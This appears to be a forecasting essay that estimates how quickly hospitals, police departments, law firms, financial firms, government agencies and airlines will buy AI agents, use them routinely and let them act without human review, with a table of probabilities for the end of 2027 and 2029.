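Hospitals will probably buy AI agents quickly because 61% of them already had generative AI in their record systems in 2025, and Epic can offer agents to the 44% that use its system. The main doubt is how agents will be defined and counted. Vendors use the word "agent" for many kinds of software, which raises the count, and the hospital association would need to add a question about agents to its survey. If it doesn't, any survey of at least 300 hospitals with a published method can be used to judge the forecast.

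Routine use will take longer. Nearly three years after the first large scribe rollouts, 45% of practices used AI in more than a quarter of visits. Agents for insurance forms started later and depend on other companies' systems. The federal rule on electronic requests will have been in force for three years by the end of 2029, which should remove the worst of the problems caused by that dependence.

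Hospitals have some reason to let agents send insurance requests unchecked, because no profession earns a fee for checking them and insurers will reject many of the bad ones. Unchecked bills are riskier, because a false claim to Medicare can bring heavy penalties. AI that reads scans on its own has to get past the FDA, Medicare and radiologists who stand to lose fees, so the forecast for it is only 12%, even by 2029.

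| Sector | Stage | Forecast | Data source | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Purchase | At least 25 of the 50 largest US city departments pay for an agent | City contracts and council records | 55% | 85% |
| Policing | Routine use | AI drafts at least a quarter of incident reports across California's ten largest city departments | Disclosures that state law requires, obtained through records requests | 10% | 30% |
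| Policing | No review | At least one of the 50 departments lets AI take and file a crime report that no employee reads | Department policies | 20% | 50% |
| Law | Purchase | At least half of the 100 largest US firms license an agent for legal work | Firms' announcements and trade surveys | 88% | 97% |
| Law | Routine use | At least half of lawyers use an agent every week | American Bar Association's technology survey | 15% | 50% |
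| Law | No review | A US state lets agents file court papers for clients with no person approving each filing | State court rules | 2% | 8% |
| Finance | Purchase | At least three-quarters of firms are adopting agents, pilots included | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey | 65% | 92% |
| Finance | Routine use | At least half of firms have moved agents past the pilot stage | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey | 45% | 80% |
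| Finance | No review | At least one British firm in ten gives agents a high degree of autonomy | Bank of England's survey | 30% | 65% |
| Government | Purchase | At least 15 of the 24 major US federal agencies list an agent in operation | Agencies' yearly public lists | 80% | 95% |
| Government | Routine use | At least a million people a month use agents on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil | Pentagon statements and audits | 35% | 65% |
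| Government | No review | A US federal agency lets AI deny benefit claims with no employee reviewing each | Agencies' lists and GAO audits | 5% | 15% |
| Aviation | Purchase | The four largest US airlines all let an agent rebook passengers | Airlines' statements | 70% | 93% |
| Aviation | Routine use | Controllers across US airspace use AI advice on congestion every day | Federal Aviation Administration statements and audits | 45% | 80% |
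| Aviation | No review | An American or European regulator approves a neural network to control an airliner in flight | Regulators' approval records | Under 1% | 2% |

Police departments can buy agents from the companies that already store their video. Routine use has a low probability because the one good trial found no time saved, some prosecutors refuse AI-written reports, and a department earns nothing extra by using the software more. The forecast for agents filing reports without review covers minor reports from the public, such as a stolen bicycle. The probability of an arrest report being filed without an officer swearing to it is under 2% at both dates.

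Large law firms have the money to buy agents early and face pressure from clients to do so. Adoption by half of all lawyers would be much harder to reach because many American lawyers work alone or in small firms. An agent that files papers by itself would also conflict with the rule that the lawyer is responsible for every citation, which courts have been enforcing for three years.

In finance, the Cambridge survey gives baselines of 52% for firms adopting agents and 23% for those past the pilot stage. The second figure is an imperfect measure of routine use because it counts firms rather than tasks, but no better yearly figure exists. The baseline for the autonomy forecast is 2%, from the Bank of England's survey. That survey has appeared every two years, so the 2028 edition would settle the forecast for 2027. Banks already let conventional software approve card payments without a person,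 so they're more used to unreviewed action than hospitals are, and their mistakes usually cause financial losses they can measure.

Government offices buy AI cheaply and approve most of it themselves. A monthly count of people running agents is a much stricter test of adoption than the million users the Pentagon has reported so far. Using agents to deny benefits is riskier for these offices, because applicants can sue or call a member of Congress. But the pressure to automate will grow. Gartner (2026) expects more than 10 billion agents to clog public services by the end of 2030 as people and companies use them to submit claims. That number is a guess, but an office that receives three times as many applications with the same staff will be tempted to let software refuse some.

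Airlines can let an agent rebook passengers without asking an aviation regulator, and customer service software commonly acts unsupervised. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration is extending an AI tool that advises on air traffic congestion to all US airspace, and that the controllers' union had no part in developing it. Controllers can ignore the tool's advice, so the estimated probability that they use it daily in 2027 is 45%. Approval for a neural network to fly an airliner would take years even if a manufacturer applied tomorrow.

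If these probabilities are about right, 7 of the 19 forecasts will have come true by the end of 2027 and 11 by the end of 2029. The results will tend to move together because a jump in agents' reliability would help in every sector. If 12 or more came true by the end of 2027, that would mean the forecasts were too low, the mistake Todd found nearly everywhere.

### Results that would favor each explanation

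For-profit hospitals offer the best test of whether hospitals adopt AI for revenue or to relieve staff. They lagged far behind nonprofits in adopting AI scribes. If they catch up on agents that find billable diagnoses but stay behind on agents that phone patients, revenue is the better explanation. If the hospitals with the most patients per employee buy phone agents first, regardless of who owns the hospital, that would support the staff-relief explanation. Payment cuts can also test why hospitals buy agents, as they can for why hospitals keep scribes. The revenue explanation predicts that hospitals will buy appeal agents fastest where insurers cut payments most.

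In 2025, hospitals using Epic's records software led other hospitals in generative AI adoption by about 20 percentage points, after adjustment. A similar lead in AI agents at the end of 2029 would support the view that vendors drive adoption, and a lead under 5 points would count against it. Police departments can help test whether institutions imitate each other. If they keep buying report-writing tools after more trials show no time saved, they are probably following each other or their supplier, since no insurer pays them for longer reports.

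The view that missing approval holds back adoption can be tested when a rule changes and the technology doesn't. Suppose the FDA clears an agent to prescribe antibiotics for strep throat. If hospitals start using it within two years, the missing approval was holding them back. If they don't, the danger, the lost fee or the extra work mattered more. The autonomous eye exam is already some evidence against the approval view, since it barely spread even with clearance and a national fee.

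Agents that phone patients are the clearest case of a tool that can be dangerous but doesn't need approval, as long as they only ask questions and pass on the answers. Hospitals could buy them today, so slow uptake would suggest that managers fear the errors themselves. But the revenue view also predicts slow uptake, because hospitals can lose money when patients stay well. A better test would compare hospitals on fixed yearly budgets, which don't lose money this way.

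Skeptics will have the better case if, at the end of 2029, most of the purchase forecasts have come true but most of the routine-use forecasts have failed. They will have been wrong if agents handle more than a quarter of insurance requests at most practices by the end of 2027, which would be faster than the adoption of scribes for patient visits.
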